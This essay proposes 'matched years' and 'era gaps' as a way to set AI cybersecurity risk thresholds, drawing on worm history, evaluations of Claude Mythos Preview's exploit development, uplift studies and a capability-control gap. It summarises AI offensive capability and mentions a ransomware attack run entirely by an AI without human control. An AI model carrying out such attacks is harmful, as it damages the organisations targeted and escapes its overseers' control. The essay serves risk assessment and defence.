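# Retrospective counterfactuals as a method for setting AI capability risk thresholds

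## Capability thresholds, baselines and the question about past defences

A retrospective counterfactual is a claim about what a present system could have done against the defences of an earlier year. Such claims offer one way to judge how dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) model is before anyone has done serious harm with it. An assessor asks which past year's defences the model would overwhelm, then tries to estimate when a later model will overwhelm the defences of its own day. The name is descriptive and is not an established term.

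Suppose someone could take a 2026 AI model back to 2005, along with the computers it needs to run. Could it disable the internet of that year? If so, what could anyone infer from that about 2028?

There is some reason to answer yes, or nearly yes, to the first question. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews the history of worms, which are malicious programs that spread from machine to machine without further help from the attacker. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Security then improved, and states have carried out the major attacks of recent years. A model able to do the work of one competent hacker would therefore have been a serious threat in 2005. But since a lone human could already do great damage then, we learn rather little from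 this about whether the model could overcome the stronger defences of 2026.

Infecting ten million machines is also some way short of disabling the internet. To make the question usable, we can define overwhelming a set of defences as causing a stated level of harm despite them, within a stated time and budget. Loose wording caused trouble in September 2026, when the head of the AI developer Anthropic warned that AI agents might take over the entire internet within a year (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quoted a specialist who wanted to know what "take over" means operationally.

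Finding that a model would overwhelm the defences of 2005 is not enough to support a forecast for 2028. If 2005 is the latest year whose defences the model would overwhelm, then 2005 is its matched year, and the era gap between the model and its matched year is 21 years. A forecast also requires premises about how fast the matched year moves forward as models improve and what defenders do in the meantime. The finding bears more directly on the present, because any organisation whose protection still meets only the standard of 2005 is exposed now.

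### What risk depends on

Risk is the harm expected over some period, given how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. An attacker must intend harm, be capable of carrying out the attack, and have access to the AI model that may supply or increase that capability. The outcome then depends on the defences. A defence is anything that makes an attack less likely to succeed, or less damaging when it does, such as repaired software, monitoring, backups, or staff who can respond at night.

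Halstead and Righetti turn most of this into a small model. For each class of attacker,

expected damage = capability × willingness × damages.

Capability is the probability, over the next year, that a randomly chosen member of the class could launch a data-damaging worm if it wanted to. Willingness is the probability that at least one member of the class would launch one if able. Damages are the economic cost of the attack. There are five classes, from hobbyists with a few days and up to $1,000 to leading states that can put a thousand people and up to $1 billion into a single operation. If pᵢ is capability times willingness for class i, the probability of at least one attack in the year is

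1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ),

that is, one minus the chance that no class attacks. With just two classes at 10% and 20%, to take made-up numbers, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. If an attack would cost $10 billion, the expected damage for the year is $2.8 billion.

Defences and access have no symbols of their own here and are included in the other terms. A hobbyist in 2025 gets a much lower value for capability than an equally skilled hobbyist in 2005, because the machines they face are better protected. Capability in this sense is a relation between an attacker and a set of defences. A retrospective counterfactual depends on that relation, because the assessor keeps the attacker's tools at their 2026 level and replaces the defences with those of another year.

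Similarly, access to a model appears to affect its risk, even when its abilities stay the same. Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and practised forecasters, using as their default scenario an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) without safeguards. The median respondent in both groups expected less risk if the developer kept the model on its own servers behind safeguards, or if vetted defenders had it four months before everyone else, though they disagreed a good deal about how much less.

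### Thresholds as a stand-in for risk

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or regulator must act, for instance by adding safeguards or limiting release. Developers use ability as a proxy for risk because they can measure it before release by testing the model. Risk also depends on the intentions of future attackers, which a developer cannot observe, and on the defences of millions of organisations, which it can see only partly.

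The substitution is most defensible where attackers are limited mainly by ability. The history of worms includes something close to a natural experiment. In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers group leaked powerful attack tools developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which Halstead and Righetti estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. It seems that willing attackers already existed and the leak gave them an ability they had lacked. Espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure require a much broader range of skills, so a test of any single ability is a weaker guide to those risks.

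Halstead and Righetti give an example of a threshold based on "elite" exploits. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and they call one elite if it gives an attacker remote control of a machine with high privileges, requires no action by the victim, and works against more than ten million systems. AI would cross the threshold if a study found that access to leading models enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop such exploits in three months of full-time work.

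A tester can answer that with a yes or a no, but Halstead and Righetti leave open the separate question of how much risk is too much. They point out that California's SB 53, a law requiring leading developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, uses a figure of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion. Two people who agree on every number in the threat model could therefore still set very different thresholds.

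### Baselines and uplift

The 25% figure describes what hackers can do with AI, but measuring what AI has added also requires knowing what they could do without it. Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with an AI system than with a stated set of tools and knowledge, called the baseline. The baseline might be a search engine, an expert colleague or last year's model. In Halstead and Righetti's study, it is a world in which AI improves no further. Marginal risk is the expected damage with the new ability minus the expected damage in that world.

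When Halstead and Righetti's respondents assumed that AI had crossed the threshold and that the ability was widely available, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Their median expected damages from all such worms rose two- to fivefold. Only 17 to 21 people answered in each round, so these figures are order-of-magnitude guides at best. The median expert expected AI to cross the threshold in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of a model that appeared in April 2026.

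### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its staff had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. It gave access to a group of large technology and security firms, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could start repairs first. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, called it the first model that a developer had restricted because of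 its destructive potential in cybersecurity.

Besides finding flaws, Claude Mythos Preview could turn them into complete attacks, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name as a primary reason for its restricted release. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, had earlier tested Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also judged the model a major advance in exploit development.

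The question about 2005 has some force because many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was already present in 2005, and a model sent back to that year could have found it. Another flaw that Anthropic showcased, in the video software FFmpeg, came from a programming mistake made in 2003 but became a vulnerability only when programmers reworked the code in 2010. Old software lacks some of today's weaknesses as well as some of today's protections, so one cannot assume that every attack that works now would have worked then.

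Carlini and colleagues claim that today's attacks have fundamentally the same shape as those of 2006, after some twenty years of relatively stable balance between attackers and defenders. If they are right, attacks from across those years are roughly comparable. They also think that models of this kind could upset the balance, which would make the two decades before 2026 a poorer guide to the years after it.

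How much the model could do against current defences is less clear. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not tell from the test whether it could attack well-defended ones. The Firefox experiment has a similar limit, since Carlini and colleagues ran it without the browser's outer layers of protection, so both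 results are strong evidence of the model's ability but much weaker evidence of the risk it poses.

Commentators also disagreed about the baseline. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models, and complained that Anthropic had not published the rate of false alarms. If cheap public models do as well, the uplift from Mythos Preview is small. The blogger Zvi replied in *Claude Mythos #2* that finding a flaw again is not a fair test once somebody has shown where to look, and challenged the doubters to find new ones of the same quality on a similar budget. Zvi puts the success rate for finding flaws at 14% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview, and for exploiting them at under 1% and 72.4%. The reply seems right about exploits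 but only partly right about discovery, where older models already had some success. An outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit one of the showpiece flaws with expert guidance, which Mythos Preview did not need. The uplift on that task may therefore have been modest for a skilled attacker, but it could be very large for a novice. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This is an anecdote without a control group, but it describes the sort of effect that uplift studies try to measure.

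When Anthropic made its announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. By 6 October 2026, Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to qualifying security professionals through a three-tier access programme. In six months, access to models of this class had expanded from about fifty organisations to a much wider, though still vetted, group.

### Three ways of setting a threshold

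An uplift study gives people a harmful task, or a safe substitute for one, and compares the performance of those who have the AI system with that of those who have only the baseline. The threshold is then a given amount of improvement. This is the most direct way to measure what a model adds, although a large improvement on a test task may be smaller against real defences.

A second approach starts from the harm. The developer writes a threat model, which describes how an ability could lead to damage and how much, and works back to the missing ability that limits attackers. That ability becomes the threshold, as with Halstead and Righetti's elite exploits. If the developer picks the wrong bottleneck, the threshold will be wrong too.

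In a retrospective comparison, the assessor starts from the defences and looks for the latest year whose defences the model would overwhelm. The threshold could then be a minimum era gap between that year and the present, perhaps the number of years defenders need to update their systems. This pattern of reasoning is not an established procedure. No developer appears to have published rules for choosing the level of harm, reconstructing the earlier year's defences, or deciding how much evidence is enough to identify that year, so anyone who uses this argument has to supply and defend those rules.

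## The argument step by step, with its arithmetic

Written out in full, the argument from a matched year to a date by which somebody must act has six premises:

1. There is a definite answer to the question of what a present AI system would do to the defences of a given past year.
2. Later defences are stronger than earlier ones, so an assessor can put years in order of how hard they would be to overwhelm.
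3. The present system would overwhelm the defences of year m, and of no later year.
4. Over recent generations of AI systems, m has moved forward at a rate that assessors can measure.
5. It will keep moving forward at that rate.
6. The danger threshold lies at the date when m reaches the present.

If all of these hold, the date follows by arithmetic. The first three concern only the present, so a reader could accept a matched year as a description of today's system and still doubt the forecast.

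The most similar published argument appears to be one about nations, in Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). Kokotajlo imagined all of 1939 Germany arriving in 1910, and guessed that it would have outranked the entire world of that year by about 400 Elo points. In chess, which uses Elo ratings, a 400-point lead means winning about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo also claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the leading state could have conquered the world of thirty years before. This resembles the third premise, with armies in place of AI systems. But Kokotajlo was asking how large a lead one AI project would need over its rivals, and did not try to measure how fast a matched year moves.

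Whether there is a definite answer about the past depends on what travels back with the system, such as its computers and its knowledge of later attacks. The ranking of years is more secure, at least since the early 2000s. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) traces the worms of the early 2000s to vulnerabilities that nearly all computers shared. Then 8,500 Microsoft employees stopped working on new Windows features for two months while engineers retrained staff to design secure software, and a growing security industry added more layers of protection. The Cloud Security Alliance's *core collapse* also describes large improvements over the past decade, especially in detecting and responding to incidents.

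Healey nevertheless expects AI to move security back towards how it was in the years of the worms. Five years ago, the first confirmed attack using a flaw came about ten months after the flaw was disclosed. It now comes after about three hours, while organisations take 243 days on average to install a patch. These figures mostly show that attackers have become faster. They do not by themselves change the ranking, which compares how the defences of different years would fare against the same attacker.

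A more serious problem is that the order of years may depend on the kind of attack. Healey distinguishes attacks that exploit widespread flaws from those that deceive a particular target, often for months. Microsoft's reforms seem to have done more against the widespread flaws. If so, a system has a separate matched year for each kind of attack. The order could also fail within a single kind if a system could overwhelm the defences of 2012 but not those of 2008. Its matched year would then be 2012, and nothing in the result would show that the order had failed.

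Placing the threshold at the crossing is a choice. It may be too early, because an attack also needs someone with the access and intent to carry it out, or too late, because attacks would succeed against organisations with older defences before m reached the present.

### Matched year, era gap and closing speed

Let m(t) be the matched year of the leading AI system at date t. The era gap is then

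g = t − m,

and the closing speed is

v = dm/dt − 1.

Here dm/dt is the number of years by which the matched year advances in each calendar year. We subtract one because the present advances too. If v is positive and stays constant, the matched year reaches the present after g/v years. If the matched year advances by one year or less per calendar year, it never reaches the present, even if every new system is better than the last.

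Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system from the start of 2024 matches 1995 and one from the start of 2026 matches 2010. The matched year m has advanced 15 years in two, or 7.5 years per year, so the closing speed v is 7.5 − 1 = 6.5. The era gap in 2026 is 16 years, so the crossing comes 16/6.5 ≈ 2.5 years later, in mid-2028. Now suppose that the assessor misjudged the older system and its true match was 2003. The gap in 2026 is still 16 years, but m has advanced by only 3.5 years per year, so the closing speed falls to 2.5 and the crossing moves to 2032.

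The table below varies the match for 2024 and keeps the 2026 system at 2010 throughout. All its figures are invented.

| Matched year of the 2024 system | Advance of m per year | Closing speed v | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 9.5 | 8.5 | late 2027 |
| 1995 | 7.5 | 6.5 | mid-2028 |
| 1999 | 5.5 | 4.5 | mid-2029 |
| 2003 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2032 |
| 2007 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2058 |
| 2008 | 1.0 | 0 | never |

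The errors are lopsided. Moving the 2024 match four years earlier than 1995 brings the crossing forward by about seven months, while moving it twelve years later delays the crossing by three decades. The reason is easy to see if we write the remaining time in terms of the two era gaps. With gaps g₁ and g₂, measured Δ years apart, it is

g₂Δ / (g₁ − g₂).

The denominator is the difference between two uncertain numbers, so when that difference is small, a modest error in either number can shift the date greatly.

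A one-year error in the 2026 match would move the crossing more than a one-year error in the 2024 match. If the 2026 system really matched 2006, and the 2024 system still matched 1995, the crossing would move to mid-2030. But the assessor can test the 2026 system now and repeat the test. For the 2024 system, the assessor may have only old results, and must compare them with even older defences that are probably worse documented. The rate therefore depends on the 2024 match, which the assessor is likely to know least about.

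Errors that affect both matches equally matter less. If the assessor was too generous by four years each time, so that the true matches were 1991 and 2006, v is still 6.5 and the crossing moves only to early 2029. Having the same people judge both systems by the same method therefore helps, even if the method has some bias. Some plausible inputs give no crossing at all, so an average crossing date may not exist. An assessor would do better to state the probability that the crossing comes before a particular year.

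These calculations all hold v constant, though there is some reason to expect it to fall. The experts surveyed for *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) thought AI would help attackers more than defenders, but that the difference would narrow over time.

### Three meanings of "overwhelm"

The definition of "overwhelm" refers to a stated level of harm, and the matched year depends heavily on the level the assessor chooses.

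The first definition requires only one serious breach. Vladimir Levin stole $10 million from Citibank in 1994, and serious breaches have been common since. Healey mentions a recent ransomware attack in which an AI system ran the whole extortion without human control. By this definition, the matched year of a 2026 system is arguably already 2026. The same is true of a competent criminal gang that uses no AI, so the definition is of very little use for identifying what AI has changed.

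Lasting control of many systems is much harder. In January 2003 the SQL Slammer worm scanned over 90% of the internet in less than ten minutes and infected nearly every vulnerable machine. The investment bank where Healey worked cut itself off from the internet for a week while it repaired the flaw, which cost millions of dollars. The worm caused mass disruption, but it carried no malicious payload and left nobody in control of the machines. Similarly, WannaCry infected millions of systems in 2017 without any help from AI, according to *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the worm.

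Smith (2026), in *The internet breaks*, quotes October 2026 news reports of newly found bugs that could allow very large-scale takeovers, and of organisations scrambling to repair them. Attackers can exploit a bug like this only until defenders respond. If the definition requires control for a month, say, the matched year will depend heavily on how quickly each year's defenders could have reacted. A test that measures only whether the system can break in would not measure their response time.

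The most demanding definition requires harm beyond recovery. Healey cites an estimate that worms caused over $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars, and the world recovered from all of them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that failure to recover by a particular date does not show that a loss is permanent, because that requires evidence about why restoration would remain out of reach. By this standard, a 2026 system may have no matched year in the internet's history.

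Irrecoverable harm also complicates the ranking of years. Defences were weaker in 1995 than in 2015, but people depended less on computers and could go back to paper more easily. Irrecoverable harm may therefore have been harder to cause through computers in 1995, in which case 1995 would rank as the better protected year.

The same 2026 system could thus have a matched year of 2026, of perhaps 2004 (an invented figure), or none. Someone might establish the match with evidence about breaches and then describe the crossing as if it meant permanent ruin. This confusion is easy when a claim names no level of harm, as in Healey's 2017 forecast that by 2025 or 2030 an attack driven by a supercomputer "could overwhelm any traditional cyber defenses on the planet". It is therefore hard to say whether events have borne the forecast out. The forecast also covers only "traditional" defences, and Healey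 thought defences that used supercomputers themselves might still react in time. The project Healey was writing for was more hopeful, and the New York Cyber Task Force's *Building a Defensible Cyberspace* (2017) concluded that defenders could gain the advantage.

A definition must also specify whose actions count. In November 2026, large outages severely disrupted Microsoft 365, several airlines and JPMorgan Chase, among others. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* (2026) reports that government officials believe neither hostile states nor criminals were responsible. The cause appears to have been the rush to patch vulnerabilities that AI had found. For setting thresholds on misuse, it seems best to exclude disruption that involves AI but no attacker from the matched year and to count it separately as harm caused by defensive work.

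Finally, the definition needs a probability of success. Kokotajlo's comparison includes one, since a lead of 400 Elo points implies winning nine times in ten. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack, so it would have passed a test that required one success in ten and failed one that required nine. Both rules are defensible, but an assessor who switches between them from one system to the next will get different matched years even if the systems are equally capable.

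### Years as a unit of measurement

Counting in years has a precedent in the study of technological progress. The research group AI Impacts uses years to measure sudden jumps in a technology, as described in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The researchers choose a metric, estimate its past rate of progress, calculate how many years the new advance would have taken at that rate, and subtract the years that actually passed. In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the past rate, so subtracting the 5 years that passed gives a jump of 95 years.

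The results can be very sensitive to the choice of trend. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the size of the steamship Great Eastern counts as a jump of around 400 years if one expects exponential growth in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years if one expects hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The choice of metric also matters. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive (Hsu's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported an earlier estimate of about 6,000), but AI Impacts found no clear jump in the cost-effectiveness of explosives.

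AI Impacts does not usually score a development with fewer than two earlier data points, because there is no earlier trend to compare it with. When progress seems to have sped up, its researchers generally wait for a third point before treating the faster rate as a new trend. By that standard, two matched years are too few for a forecast.

There is also a difference between the two uses of years. AI Impacts compares a technology with its own past, on a single metric. A matched year compares attackers with defenders, and the "years" are years of progress in defence. How fast the matched year moves therefore depends on how quickly defences were improving at the time, as well as on AI. To see this, imagine that we could put both on one scale, with A(t) for the strength of the leading AI system at date t and D(y) for the strength of the defences of year y. The matched year is the year for which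 D(m) = A(t), and it advances at the rate

dm/dt = A′(t) / D′(m),

which is the yearly gain in AI strength divided by the yearly gain in defences around the matched year. The matched year races through periods when defences hardly improved, and slows down when it reaches periods of rapid improvement.

In the invented example, the 2024 system matches the defences of 1995 and the 2026 system matches those of 2010. Suppose that defences gained 1 unit a year from 1995 to 2005, and have gained 3 units a year since then. If the defences of 1995 are set at zero, those of 2010 stand at 25 and those of 2026 at 73. AI has therefore gained 25 units in two years, or 12.5 a year, and is 48 units behind defences that gain 3 a year. It closes the gap at 9.5 units a year, so the crossing comes after 48/9.5 ≈ 5 years, in early 2031. That is more than two and a half years later than the earlier estimate of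 mid-2028, which used the same two matches and also assumed that AI improves steadily.

Future years may be even more unequal in how much progress they contain. Kokotajlo reckons that if the future resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as thirty years was then. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly describes "a century in a decade" of technological progress. If AI accelerates software repair as much as attacks, the last few years of an era gap could contain more defensive progress than all the others combined, and the matched year would advance much more slowly as it approached the present. If AI accelerates only attacks, the crossing could come sooner than a constant v implies.

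### The capability–control gap

A quantity that Sienicki and Sienicki define looks much like the era gap. They write

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, then dG/dt > 0 and the gap widens. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a control lag, which exists when consequential changes to AI systems arrive at shorter intervals than people need to assess them and respond. And they allow for a critical value, G_crit, at which the controls no longer meet their requirements.

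The argument uses no numbers because the two quantities have no common scale. Converting each to an index between 0 and 1 would not make them comparable, and a single overall score could hide a failure at one critical point. A widening gap does not establish that catastrophe is coming, because safeguards may have margin to spare. A gap that has stopped growing may also already be unsafe.

The matched year partly supplies the missing scale, because it compares attack with defence by which would win. If we draw A and D as two curves on one chart, a gap of the Sienickis' kind is the vertical distance between them at the present date. The era gap is the horizontal distance back to the year when defences were at AI's present level. In the example above, AI is 48 units below the defences of 2026, so at 3 units a year the era gap is 16 years.

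C_control includes a developer's own restrictions on its model, which a matched year usually leaves out. Two equally able models would have the same matched year even if anyone could download one of them and only vetted defenders could use the other. Putting the danger threshold at the crossing amounts to setting G_crit at zero, where AI and current defences are equally strong, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical boundary and point out that some domains may need several criteria.

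The vertical and horizontal gaps can also move in opposite directions. Suppose defences gained 1 unit a year around the matched year, they now gain 3, and AI gains 2. The matched year then advances by two years per year, so the era gap shrinks by a year every year and AI appears to be catching up. But the lead of current defences over AI grows by 1 unit a year. Once the matched year entered the period of faster improvement, it would advance by only two-thirds of a year per year, and the era gap would start to grow again. To foresee this, an assessor has to measure how much defences have improved between the matched year and today, because testing more AI systems against old defences would not reveal it.

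## What is held fixed when a present system is moved to the past

The phrase "a 2026 system against the defences of 2005" describes many situations, but the arithmetic of matched years relies on there being only one. The system might arrive with its own data centre or have to run on the computers of 2005. It might remember every software flaw that researchers have published since then, or none of them. Until an assessor settles points like these, the first premise, that there is a definite answer about the past, cannot be true.

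### Closest worlds

The best-known theory of counterfactuals comes from the philosopher David Lewis. His *Counterfactuals* (1973) proposes that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some possible world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. Whether a counterfactual is true therefore depends on what makes one world closer than another.

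Choosing the closest possible world by overall resemblance gives the wrong answer in some cases. Kit Fine pointed out that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a catastrophe, yet a world in which the signal failed would be far more like ours. In 1979 Lewis answered by ranking the criteria for closeness. The first is to avoid large and widespread breaches of the laws of nature, the second is to match actual history exactly for as long as possible, and the third is to avoid small breaches. Approximate resemblance afterwards counts for little or nothing. The closest world in which Nixon presses the button is therefore exactly like ours until shortly before, when a tiny breach of the laws of nature changes his decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that attempts to settle particular counterfactuals by similarity have still drawn intense criticism.

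Lewis's ranking of possible worlds may select the wrong one for an assessor. A data centre appearing from nowhere in 2005 would be more than a tiny breach of natural law. A world in which engineers developed AI twenty years sooner is arguably closer to ours, but defenders there would also have AI and the software of 2005 would be different, so that world would not contain the defences the assessor wanted to test.

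Causal models, one of the more recent approaches that the encyclopedia covers, fit the purpose better. The analyst writes an equation for how each variable depends on the others, sets one variable to a new value, and leaves the remaining equations alone, without asking how the variable came to have that value. Here we might write

harm = f(system, knowledge, computers, response, exposure),

where "response" is what defenders do during the attack and "exposure" is how much an attacker could damage through the network. The supposition sets the first variable to its 2026 value. The assessor still has to choose the other four, and even with only two options for each there are 2⁴ = 16 different questions, which may have different matched years.

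### The criteria of Tetlock and Belkin

Historians and political scientists have faced similar choices for longer. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), gave six criteria for a good historical counterfactual. Its author should:

- state exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow;
- connect the two by principles that are compatible with each other and with the change;
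- alter as few well-established facts as possible;
- respect established theory;
- respect established statistical generalisations;
- draw testable implications from the connecting principles and check them against other evidence.

The second criterion, which philosophers call cotenability, causes the most trouble here. Lebow's *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000) explains it with a dispute about American railways. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the nineteenth-century economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, partly because people would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that a society with the technology to build cars would almost certainly have built railways too, so Fogel's explanation undercut his supposition that there were no railways.

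An assessor can easily make the same mistake by supposing that attackers had a 2026 model in 2005 because AI had progressed faster. Microsoft would then probably have had one too, and would have used it to find flaws in Windows. To avoid this, the assessor has to suppose that the attacker has a single system, without the faster AI progress that would have produced it.

Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, defends surgical suppositions of this kind. Suppose that a bacterial culture doubles every hour and has just reached 4,000 cells. If there had been 8,000 instead, there would be 16,000 an hour later. We can know this because the principle of growth still holds, even though the culture could not have reached 8,000 by then. Similarly, we don't need to explain how the model got to 2005 to work out what it would do there.

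I think Virmajoki is right about the logic, but the surgical version gives the attacker a monopoly.

A system moved to 2005 could overwhelm the defences of that year if only attackers had it. Attackers in 2028 will not have that advantage, since defenders will be using similar models, and Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first. The same system might therefore make little headway in 2028.

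The third criterion, which historians call the minimal-rewrite rule, is meant to exclude scenarios such as Napoleon with missiles. A 2026 model in 2005 is the same kind of scenario, and Lebow would class it as a "miracle" counterfactual. His other category is the "plausible-world" counterfactual, such as Archduke Franz Ferdinand surviving his visit to Sarajevo, which required only that the procession keep to its planned route. Lebow values miracle counterfactuals because they make people think about questions they would otherwise miss, and he exempts them from real-world tests. On that view, they are poorly suited to dating a threshold.

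Virmajoki is more permissive and accepts a far-fetched supposition if the outcome really depends on it, but concedes that such claims are hard to evaluate because there are no similar cases to compare them with. This difficulty is smaller for software than for historical cases such as Napoleon's, because old programs still run. Experimenters can run a new system against them and fix many of these choices in the design of the experiment.

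### What the system brings with it

A model moved to 2005 with everything it learned in training would know about two decades of flaws published after that date, many of them in software that people were already using. The flaw behind WannaCry in 2017 also affected Windows XP, which Microsoft released in 2001. Even a mediocre attacker would be formidable with that knowledge. But nobody in 2026 has a list of the flaws that researchers will publish by 2047, so a result that depends on this knowledge is no guide to how the system would fare against current defences.

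Much of the model's ability comes from text written after 2005, so removing the later knowledge by training only on earlier text would produce a different and probably much weaker model. "The same system without the later knowledge" therefore has a cotenability problem of its own. A reasonable compromise is to let the system keep general techniques, which may also work on future software, and to discount its memory of particular flaws. The cleanest evidence comes from old flaws that nobody knew about until a model found them, such as the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which Claude Mythos Preview could not have remembered.

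An assessor who moves a 2026 model to 2005 normally has to move its hardware too, because the model would run extremely slowly, if at all, on the computers of 2005. In November 2005 the fastest supercomputer in the world, IBM's BlueGene/L, performed about 280 trillion calculations per second. A single Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform nearly 1,000 trillion, though at lower precision, and developers run leading models on many such chips at once. Even with its own hardware, the model could not run copies of itself on the 2005 machines it captured. A model attacking data centres in 2026 might be able to do so, and a test against the defences of 2005 would miss that danger.

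People have argued online about a more extreme version of this problem: whether someone from 2020 could take over the world of 1200. Most people cannot draw a working bicycle. A bicycle expert could perhaps make one from wood, cast iron and leather, but without the machines that produce good parts it would hardly be worth riding. Even sending everyone from 2020 might not be enough. Together they know how to use the tools of 2020 to make more of those tools, but societies discard old methods and may no longer know how to develop modern tools from those of 1200.

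The conquistadors are a partial counterexample. Cortés's shipbuilder, Martín López, directed local workers in building a fleet on Lake Texcoco, although the most important components came from Spanish ships. Newcomers seem able to do a great deal with a modest advantage if they have allies and can bring the parts that are hardest to make.

A language model's training text probably covers the computers of 2015 much more thoroughly than those of 1988, even though it includes far more about old technology than any one person has read. Many of the tools the model relies on would also not work on the older machines. A system might therefore do worse against an earlier year's defences because its training and tools are less suited to that year's technology. This could produce the anomaly in which a system overwhelms the defences of 2012 but not those of 2008.

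### Whether past defenders may respond

Defences include people, who react. Virmajoki gives the western front of the First World War as an example. Each side countered the other's offensives, and the positions stayed where they were. We can ask what an offensive would have achieved if the enemy had replied as usual, or if the enemy had not replied at all. Both questions are legitimate, provided the author makes clear which one they are asking.

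Tests on AISI's simulated corporate network, which had no active defenders, address the second kind of question. A matched year based on such tests will probably be later than one based on tests with defenders who can respond, so the era gap will look smaller. In 2005, defenders could respond by simply unplugging the cable, much as Healey's bank had done in 2003.

An assessor who wants a forecast should also assume that the defenders of 2005 know that AI agents can write their own attacks. Real administrators in 2005 had never heard of such agents, and their bewilderment would help the attacker. But that bewilderment comes from moving the system to the past, and defenders in 2028 will not share it. Virmajoki recommends holding fixed whatever would change only because the scenario is strange. For example, if we ask what someone would have had for breakfast without any oatmeal in the kitchen,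 we assume that its disappearance did not make them paranoid.

Lebow doubts that anyone can hold the rest of the world fixed in this way. If Nixon, who was more hawkish than Kennedy, had won the 1960 election, he might have ordered an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But he might also have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If that had brought down Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

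An AI attack in 2005 could similarly change the conditions for its own later stages, for instance by prompting emergency repairs. Uncertainty also grows with each step. Lebow calculates that a chain of five steps, each with a probability of 50%, has a 3% chance of being completed. Claims about the first day of an attack are therefore much more reliable than claims about the first month.

An assessor can test whether an attack gets into old software, but needs expert judgement to estimate how the administrators of 2005 would have reacted. Such judgement is sensitive to how the question is worded. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when some peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when every more violent outcome became impossible. The two answers should logically agree, but the experts saw substantially more room for events to have gone differently when they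 considered the second question.

A matched year is the same kind of boundary. The answers to "Until what year could this system have overwhelmed the defences?" and "From what year could the defences have held?" should be adjacent years. An assessor should ask both questions and treat any gap between the answers as a sign of how uncertain the match is.

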